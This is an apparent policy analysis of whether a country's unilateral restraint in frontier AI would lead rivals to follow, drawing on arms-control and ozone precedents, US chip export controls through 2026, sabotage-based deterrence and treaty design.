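The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of the idea in 1962, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that one side first takes a step small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, but large enough to convince its rival that something has changed. The first side invites the rival to respond without demanding any particular concession. If the rival responds, the first side takes a larger step; if not, the first side keeps taking small steps for a while, according to Bunn's *Biden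 Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023).

Bunn credits this approach with the fastest nuclear reductions in history. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet Union soon announced similar cuts. But the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its leaders also wanted to collect weapons from republics that might leave.

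The arms-control researcher Bidgood, who favours GRIT, cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes, so a state that cooperates in the early rounds may cheat in later ones.

### Why a rival might do less

The pessimistic theory comes from the economist Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991). In the model, every country benefits from every cut in pollution but pays only for its own. Each country therefore cuts until a further cut would cost it more than it would gain. If one country then goes further, the air is cleaner for everybody and additional cuts are worth less to the others, so they cut less, which is a form of free riding.

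Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give an example with five countries. At first one country cuts emissions by 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. When the first country raises its cut to 40, each of the others reduces its own to 46. The total rises by only six units, to 224, because the other four countries offset four of the first country's ten extra units.

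That is still an improvement, but Hoel found that it can disappear if the countries later negotiate. Suppose two countries, A and B, would have agreed to cut 50 units each, and A commits to cutting 20 before the talks begin.

1. If the talks fail, B will still enjoy the benefit of A's 20 units without paying for them.
2. B therefore has less to lose from failure and can hold out for better terms.
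3. A can't offer the 20 units in exchange for anything, because it has already promised them.
4. If B now agrees to cut only 25 and A ends up cutting 60, the total is 85. It would have been 100 if A had waited.

The same thing could happen with AI. If the United States permanently stopped developing frontier AI, the danger to everyone might fall, and China would have less reason to accept limits of its own. But this argument holds only if the country that stops keeps its promise even when talks fail. If it will resume unless its rival responds, it keeps its bargaining position.

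Hoel assumed that a good example would not move anyone. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, who played the pollution game in groups of five for ten rounds. In half the groups, one player chose first. These leaders mostly began by cutting pollution by about as much as was best for the whole group, and most of the followers took advantage of them.

Other countries might show more restraint if they learned something from the leader. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) shows that a country can persuade others to cut pollution by revealing that cuts are cheap. Brandt also warns that the country that moves first is usually the one that expects the largest response, so it is likely to be disappointed. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, a literature review by Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, found three ways in which other countries offset a leader's cuts and six in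 which they add to them. The reviewers think the positive effects may well be larger, although most are hard to measure. Leaders do best if they produce useful knowledge, have credibility abroad and resemble the largest polluters.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological warfare, dispose of its stocks of biological weapons and limit its research to defence (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The country lost little militarily, because the weapons were unpredictable and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

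Britain had also given up its biological weapons and was proposing a treaty against them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft.

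At the end of 1971, just before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how newly discovered biotechnologies drove the programme. So Soviet leaders saw more promise in these weapons while American leaders were giving them up.

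Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the United States had really stopped. In the late 1960s, American intelligence spread false hints of a secret biological weapons programme to mislead the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The United States did give up a real weapons programme, but its own deception could be part of the reason this failed to convince the Soviet Union.

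### Three moratoria on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a binding agreement, while they negotiated a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) describes pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, in September 1961, with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States followed two weeks later.

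Public fear of radioactive fallout then pushed the governments back towards a treaty, according to the online history *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union printed the speech in its main newspapers and paused its own tests. Negotiators finished a treaty in about six weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect with its own instruments, but allowed underground tests.

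Kennedy's promise required the United States to give up little because it had completed a large series of tests in 1962. Bunn notes that Kennedy's staff had also consulted Soviet officials before the speech, and that the two governments had been discussing a ban for five years.

Mikhail Gorbachev had much less success in August 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing. That December, the White House called a complete ban a long-term objective and linked it to deep arms reductions and better verification, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after almost 19 months.

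A third attempt began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev announced another moratorium a year later. President François Mitterrand stopped French tests in 1992, which apparently surprised his own military (*The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, 2021). That year the US Senate voted 55 to 40 for an American moratorium (The Reagan Vision, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*). Britain had to stop too because it used the American test site.

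These moratoria led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, though France and China each tested again before signing it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has not entered into force. Its worldwide network of monitoring stations was built anyway, and the five main nuclear powers continued to refrain from explosive testing into the 2020s.

### The ban on aerosol sprays

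In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. American shoppers had already begun to avoid the sprays, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes.

Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose companies were large producers of CFCs, only capped production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as companies used more CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

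The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, nine years after the American ban. It required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to report their production and trade, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join. By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the need for limits in 1986.

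The aerosol ban still helped by showing that companies could replace CFCs cheaply and by giving American producers a reason to want rules that also bound their foreign competitors. But it weakened the American position in one way that resembles Hoel's argument. The treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels, so European countries could make some of theirs by replacing CFCs in aerosols, while American companies had to make harder cuts.

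### The anti-satellite pledge

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind. The promise did not cover possession of the missiles or their use in war.

Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and other countries made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make it. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the ground. Bunn observed in June 2023 that Russia and China had still not joined.

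### What the first steps had in common

| First step | Cheap for the leader? | Visible? | Reversible? | Treaty with checks? | Response of the main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Barely | Slowly | Treaty in 1972, without checks | Secret expansion |
| All tests, 1958 | Less so | Mostly | Within months | None by 1961 | Stopped, then resumed |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Within months | Yes, in 1963 | Followed |
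| All tests, 1985 | Less so | Mostly | Within months | No | Kept testing |
| All tests, from 1990 | Yes, after the Cold War | Mostly | Within months | Signed in 1996, not in force | Followed |
| Aerosols, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 1987 | Partly followed |
| Satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Yes | At once | No | Refused |

Having little to give up made it easier for leaders to move first, but it did not make rivals follow. The biological-weapons and anti-satellite decisions both required little sacrifice, and in each case the most important rivals refused to stop. Whether countries can see what their rivals are doing seems to matter more. Atmospheric nuclear tests could be observed from abroad, whereas the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. A reversible first step is safer to take, but reversibility also lets the other side end the arrangement quickly,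 as happened with the nuclear test moratorium in 1961.

When other countries match one country's restraint, they may have planned to do so anyway. Most of the countries that joined the anti-satellite pledge had no anti-satellite missiles to test. Sweden banned aerosols at about the same time as the United States because its government had read the same research. When Gorbachev announced his second moratorium in October 1991, the Soviet Union had already lost its main nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan, after local protests.

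The clearest cases of one country following another's restraint in nuclear testing are the Soviet response to Kennedy in 1963 and the American moratorium of 1992. The Soviet Union stopped testing within weeks of Kennedy's speech, although it too had recently finished a large series of tests. Congress imposed the American moratorium on a president who wanted to continue testing, after the Soviet and French decisions to stop had weakened the case for more tests. But the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than either country's example.

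CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, found that cooperation is more likely to begin and to last when governments are not worried about which side gains more, when they think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Frontier AI currently meets none of these conditions well.

### A comparable first step in AI

The easiest steps in AI concern how governments themselves use it. The Biden administration promised that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's president endorsed the same principle in 2024. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recommends human control over all lethal force and crisis hotlines for incidents involving automated systems. It argues that such measures need no trust, because each country benefits from them whatever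 its rival does. For the same reason, they reveal little about a country's intentions, since in Kydd's model a hostile state would take them too.

To send a stronger signal, the United States would have to give up some of its lead. For example, the government could ban American companies for three months from training any model with more compute than the largest so far, and offer to extend the ban if China took a similar step. The United States would lose at most three months of its lead of about seven months. Companies would keep their chips and staff, so they could resume quickly. Because the ban would lapse if China didn't reciprocate, it would also avoid most of the bargaining problem that Hoel described.

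Such a limit might persuade China that the danger is real. American developers have seen the most capable models, and a government that gave up revenue and time would show that it took their warnings seriously. But China might also suspect that secret work was continuing. In January 2026, Ferguson recounts, the Pentagon announced that it wanted to create an "AI-first warfighting force". If the Pentagon pursued that plan during a civilian pause, the contradiction could do as much harm as the false hints about biological weapons.

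Outsiders would also find a training limit much harder to check than a halt to atmospheric tests, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. The United States could invite foreign inspectors into its largest sites, much as Bunn suggested letting Chinese or Russian experts observe American weapons-maintenance experiments. It could also leave a large new data centre switched off, which would be more expensive but easy to see.

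Judging by the earlier cases, allies without frontier developers would endorse the limit within months and give up almost nothing. China would be unlikely to match it that quickly unless the two governments had prepared it together and agreed how to verify it. The Soviet Union responded to Kennedy's limit on nuclear testing within weeks, but only after five years of talks. When Gorbachev later suspended Soviet tests for almost 19 months, the United States never joined him. An American AI pause of that length would use up a seven-month lead unless Chinese progress slowed by more than 60%.

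If China did respond, the next step would have to be larger. Wheeler's objection would then be especially strong, because each country would have most to gain from cheating when superintelligence seemed close. Three months of restraint on ordinary training runs would be weak evidence of what either government would do at that point.

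## Can a country that holds back slow the others by export controls or threats?

A country that stops building frontier AI could try to slow the others by denying them chips or threatening to sabotage their work. The United States already denies China its best chips, but it does so to stay ahead and has not stopped building.

### Why a few countries can deny advanced chips

Companies in several countries help make a leading AI chip, and at most stages only one, two or three companies are good enough. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the chips with specialised software, most of it also American. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light, one layer at a time. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light of a very short wavelength, which can print the finest patterns in a single pass. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has only older machines and needs several passes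 to print such layers. Each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips.

In Taiwan, TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory at the leading standard.

The United States can restrict parts of this chain that lie outside its borders. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Every leading chip factory uses American tools, so TSMC may need an American licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer.

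### US controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The controls have expanded since 2022, with several reversals.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia designs slower versions for China. |
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover those versions too. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
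| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights. In May the Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule. |
| April 2025 | The H20 now needs a licence, which in effect ends sales. |
| August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. |
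| January 2026 | The department starts to consider applications to sell the stronger H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access and adds licences for five more countries. |

The department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H20 scores about 2,400. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, though the H200 has more memory.

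The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. The rule applies to the chips themselves because the department had long held that remote use is not an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit for "significant" compute is 12 million TPP (total processing performance) across all linked sites, or about 760 H100s, so the rule covers projects far smaller than frontier training. Data centres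 already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The remote-access limit does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from China.

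As of early December 2026, Nvidia still cannot sell China its best chips, the Blackwell generation and later. It can sell the H200 under licence, and Washington has approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

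However, few H200s have reached China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s arrived in August under China's own import licences, which required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

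### How much compute the controls remove

Rented compute is the easiest loss to estimate. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at Hutong Research who estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented compute would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If China has about 1.7 million at home, one million abroad would be 37% of the total, reasonably close to the analyst's 30%.

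If the November rule removed all of this, Chinese companies would lose about a third of their compute. If their compute then grew at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, they would make up the loss in about four months. The setback would last longer if the rule also slowed their growth, which seems likely. Tencent told investors that its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data-centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. One analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI would suffer most because they would have to rent from their larger rivals.

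Smuggling offsets some of the loss, but nobody knows how much. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be equivalent to at least a million H100s. Either smuggled chips make up more than half of the compute inside China, or the estimate of 1.7 million is too low.

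Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China, because many pass through other countries. Those that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. That would buy about 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts in total. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on other years and routes, and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

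Suspected smuggling has led to criminal investigations. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides compute to Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers from outside China when the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips reached $2.8 million in early November, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The rising price suggests that the controls make chips scarce even if many get through.

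Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Hutong estimates that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

But part of the shortage is China's own choice. In November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. They would have added about 35% to the compute China has at home, so attributing the whole shortage to American controls would overstate their effect. Chinese companies also have less money than their American rivals, so they would probably be behind in compute even under free trade.

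### China's counter-controls

China can retaliate because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licence requirement remains in force.

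In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over foreign products that contained Chinese material, much as the United States does with chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have applied its trade blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

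The threat seems to influence how strictly Washington enforces its own rules. When Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the United States issued its remote-access rule a week after China extended the pause, and China did not immediately respond with new mineral controls. Instead, it renewed a separate suspension of restrictions on minerals including gallium and germanium until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). With two deadlines in January, China can still retaliate soon if talks go badly.

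### Controls after the United States has stopped

The United States could stop frontier development at home and deny chips to everyone who continued. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill combines a domestic moratorium with an export ban, and Amodei's September essay pairs a slower pace with tighter chip controls. Denying chips is meant to answer the objection that a country hands its lead to its rival if it stops.

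The United States could legally restrict chip exports while holding back, because the government's authority over chips does not depend on whether American companies train models. But keeping China behind would be much harder. A control that delays China by four months can add four months to the American lead while American companies keep building, but once they have stopped, it only postpones the day when China passes them.

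The delay depends on how much compute the controls remove and how fast the remaining compute grows. If the controls divide China's compute by k and it then grows g-fold a year, China is set back by 12 × ln k / ln g months. At 3.3-fold growth, removing a third of the compute delays China by four months, removing three-quarters delays it by 14, and removing nine-tenths delays it by 23. If better methods also halved the compute developers needed each year, the four-month delay would fall to less than three months.

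Slowing the growth of a developer's compute has a larger effect over time. A developer that needed ten times its present compute would get it in 1.9 years if its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, but in 3.3 years if it only doubled each year. Controls on chipmaking tools would therefore matter more to an abstaining country than controls on finished chips, because they limit how fast China can expand its own production.

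The American advantage in chips might also fade. A ban only on training would leave much of American demand for chips in place, because companies would still need them to run existing models for their customers. If the country also froze data centres, Nvidia would lose most of its home market and have less to spend on better designs. It would then have a strong reason to lobby for exports, as it did for months before the government eased the rules on the H200. The government would also have to guard millions of chips already in the country, since any that training companies no longer needed would fetch a high price abroad.

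Export controls could still slow China for a year or two after the United States stopped developing frontier AI, and for longer if the Netherlands and Japan withheld their chipmaking machines. That would give governments time to negotiate, but the controls could not keep China below a fixed level of AI capability indefinitely.

### How allies and China might respond

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking tools partly because of American pressure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both as unwilling participants that still resist some American demands. Bills in the Senate would compel them to match American restrictions. At present they can expect access to American AI and a share of the related business. If the United States stopped building frontier AI and also denied them chips, they would be giving up sales to China to protect an American lead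 that no longer existed. They might still comply if they feared superintelligence themselves, but Washington would have to convince them of that danger, which would apply equally to an American project.

China would probably see the policy as containment. In September 2026, American executives called for a slowdown and officials rejected one. Several Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, thought both groups wanted to hold China back. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua expected no company to stop: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Qi also pointed out that Amodei's proposal came with demands for stricter controls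 on China.

Global Times is a nationalist newspaper, and its choice of experts is weak evidence of what officials believe in private. Ma's complaint that the United States asks others to slow down while it keeps developing AI would no longer apply if the United States had stopped and Chinese inspectors could confirm it. Its chip ban would still look like containment unless it also promised to lift the ban once China accepted the same limits. That promise would give the United States something to bargain with, although China might accept, stockpile chips and then break the deal.

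Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, concedes that controls on chipmaking tools have limited Huawei and SMIC in the near term, but argues that the controls have also sped up work on domestic alternatives, which remain one to two generations behind. As China depends less on American technology, the United States has less to offer or withhold in later talks. The Cairo Review essay, by a writer who has worked with Graylin, makes a similar case and adds that the controls have made cooperation on AI safety harder.

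China kept out the H200s in Hong Kong partly to protect domestic chipmakers, even though its companies were eager to buy the better American chips. Relaxing the controls would therefore probably not end China's drive for self-reliance. Earlier controls may have created that drive, but lifting controls now would mostly give Chinese developers more compute while the domestic chip industry kept growing.

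### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could also threaten to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers can already deter one another in this way. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state may dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, they may all face catastrophe. The rivals lose in both cases, so they have reason to disable the project while they can, and a state that expects this will not try to build it.

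Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

1. Spies find out how far the project has advanced.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.

They advise governments to make these steps clear to one another, put large data centres far from cities and eventually agree on inspections, to make a dispute over AI less likely to grow into a general war.

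A state could make such a threat without building frontier AI. For its rivals to believe the threat, the state would need good intelligence on where they train their models and how close they are to superintelligence, a way to do serious damage, and the ability to withstand retaliation. It would also have to convince them that it would leave them alone if they stayed below a stated limit, since a rival that expects an attack anyway gains nothing by stopping.

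The United States meets more of these conditions than any other country that might abstain, but its cyberattacks would become less effective if it froze its models while China's improved. Chinese defenders would have the better tools, and the second and third steps would become less reliable each year. Missiles would remain effective for longer, but China has nuclear weapons. A middle power without a strong military could hardly make the threat.

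Abstention would also make the stated motive for the threat easier to believe, because a country with no project of its own could not be clearing the way for its own superintelligence. But deterrence would no longer be mutual. China could not answer sabotage of its data centres by sabotaging an American training run, so it might attack something else, such as the electricity grid.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on striking first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Leaders might hesitate to risk a war over an uncertain forecast, and a rival that expected this would carry on.

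MIRI has focused on where to set the limit. If governments wait until AI is rapidly improving itself, they may have only weeks to notice and agree on a response, so the threat would have to apply to an earlier stage that others can observe. Other countries can see the size of a data centre but not a better training method. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage to detect what can't be seen, which might work because AI companies have often had weak security. But a company that feared sabotage would tighten its security, spread its training over more sites and keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so even a successful attack might only delay the project by months.

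The Cairo Review essay warns that uncertainty could lead to war. As developers approach systems that might count as general intelligence, the American or Chinese government could attack the other's data centres because it wrongly believed it was about to lose. China might also move against Taiwan if it thought American companies using Taiwanese chips were close to success. Both dangers exist even if neither government has declared a policy of sabotage. Clear limits could reduce them, but only if both governments can tell whether a project has crossed a limit.

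### A refusal by the Netherlands or Taiwan

A Dutch ban on ASML's exports would gradually affect all the leading AI companies, whereas a Dutch ban on frontier training would change nothing at them. Existing factories would keep printing chips with the machines they have, but production would stop expanding over the following year or two. If ASML also stopped servicing its machines abroad, output would fall sooner, because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

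Taiwan could act faster by stopping exports of AI chips. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the compute that will exist a year from now has not yet been installed, and Taiwan would make most of the chips for it. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factory in Arizona could at first replace only some of those chips. Developers would still have their present chips, which are enough for many frontier training runs, so an export ban would limit the growth of compute without stopping research.

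A Dutch or Taiwanese refusal to supply anyone would avoid some of the problems of an American ban. China could not easily call it containment, because American companies would lose the most. It also would not depend on either country staying ahead in AI. The Dutch government has shown that it can block sales, as it has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. But it blocked those sales under American pressure, and it has never refused to supply the United States.

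The United States could respond forcefully. ASML depends on American components, including the light sources in its best machines, so Washington could stop ASML's production. It could also impose tariffs or reduce its military support. Taiwan relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help against a Chinese invasion, so its government would risk the island's security to slow a technology that might endanger everyone. China might also retaliate. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order taking control of the company within weeks.

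Supplier countries might achieve more by threatening to cut off supplies than by cutting them off, provided several made the threat together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could announce that they would keep supplying both superpowers only while both accepted inspections of their largest data centres. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would need a few years to replace these suppliers. If so, a cutoff would delay them for much longer than the four months China would lose if it lost all its rented compute. But the suppliers could use the threat only once, because both superpowers would start replacing them as soon as they heard it.

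## What happens to international rules when one country stays outside them?

A country can also opt out of the rules for AI while continuing to build it. The damage this does depends on what the rules are meant to prevent.

### Shared efforts and weakest links

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains why some international efforts survive a holdout and others fail. He studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. He divides them into five types, and AI has a plausible counterpart for each.

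| Type | Example | Effect of one holdout | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | In proportion to its size | Reducing fraud and cyberattacks that use AI |
| Weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Can undo everyone else's work | Preventing a superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | None, if another country does the job | Discovering how to control advanced AI |
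| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | Gives others a reason to resume | Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions |
| Coordination | Common technical standards | Mostly hurts the holdout | Shared tests and incident reports |

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 18% a year. If nine stop, it falls to 2%, so every country that abstains makes the world safer and one holdout does limited harm. But suppose the first superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. If nine developers stop, the tenth still causes the catastrophe, though perhaps later. Smallpox was a problem of the second kind. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and if the virus had kept circulating there, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

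MIRI treats superintelligence as a weakest-link problem, in which a single careless project outside an agreement could cancel out the sacrifices of every country inside it. It adds that partial membership could raise the danger at first, because the most careful countries would slow down while the most reckless moved ahead.

Opponents of AI treaties start from different assumptions. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) treat American leadership more like a single best effort, since they expect the whole world to benefit from it. They cite research that found AI unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also expect authoritarian governments to break any agreement, and conclude that American restraint would only help rivals catch up.

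In January 2025, well before models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside websites, McBride and Thierer cited China's refusal to sign a non-binding document on military AI as evidence that it would not take part. Two weeks after their essay appeared, China signed the Paris declaration and the United States did not. These decisions don't show much about who would keep a binding promise. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence for McBride and Thierer's view.

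Some dangers from AI probably grow with each developer that contributes to them, while others need only one developer. An agreement to reduce AI-assisted fraud could therefore work with many countries missing, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence could work only if the countries outside it lacked the means to build superintelligence.

### Thresholds for entry into force

Many treaties bind nobody until enough countries have joined, so the first to sign don't have to act alone. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 members that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

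A threshold can also give one country great bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if its members were responsible for at least 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify it, so the decision fell to Russia, with 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

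The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 countries that must all ratify it before it can take effect. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it still lacks ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia.

A threshold based on compute would work badly for an AI treaty. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself. All countries except China together have about 90%, so only a threshold above that would make China's membership necessary, and it would also give many smaller hosts of AI chips a veto. Naming the United States and China as required members would be simpler. Each would then have a veto, but a treaty missing either one could hardly prevent superintelligence anyway.

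### Trade measures and benefits for members

The Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, although they could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the rules. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. In 1990 members also set up a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals, and China and India joined the protocol within about two years.

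Almost every country is now a member of the Montreal Protocol, and global consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Because nearly every country joined, governments rarely had to use the trade measures against non-members. But cheap substitutes for the chemicals made joining easier, and there is no cheap substitute for a frontier model.

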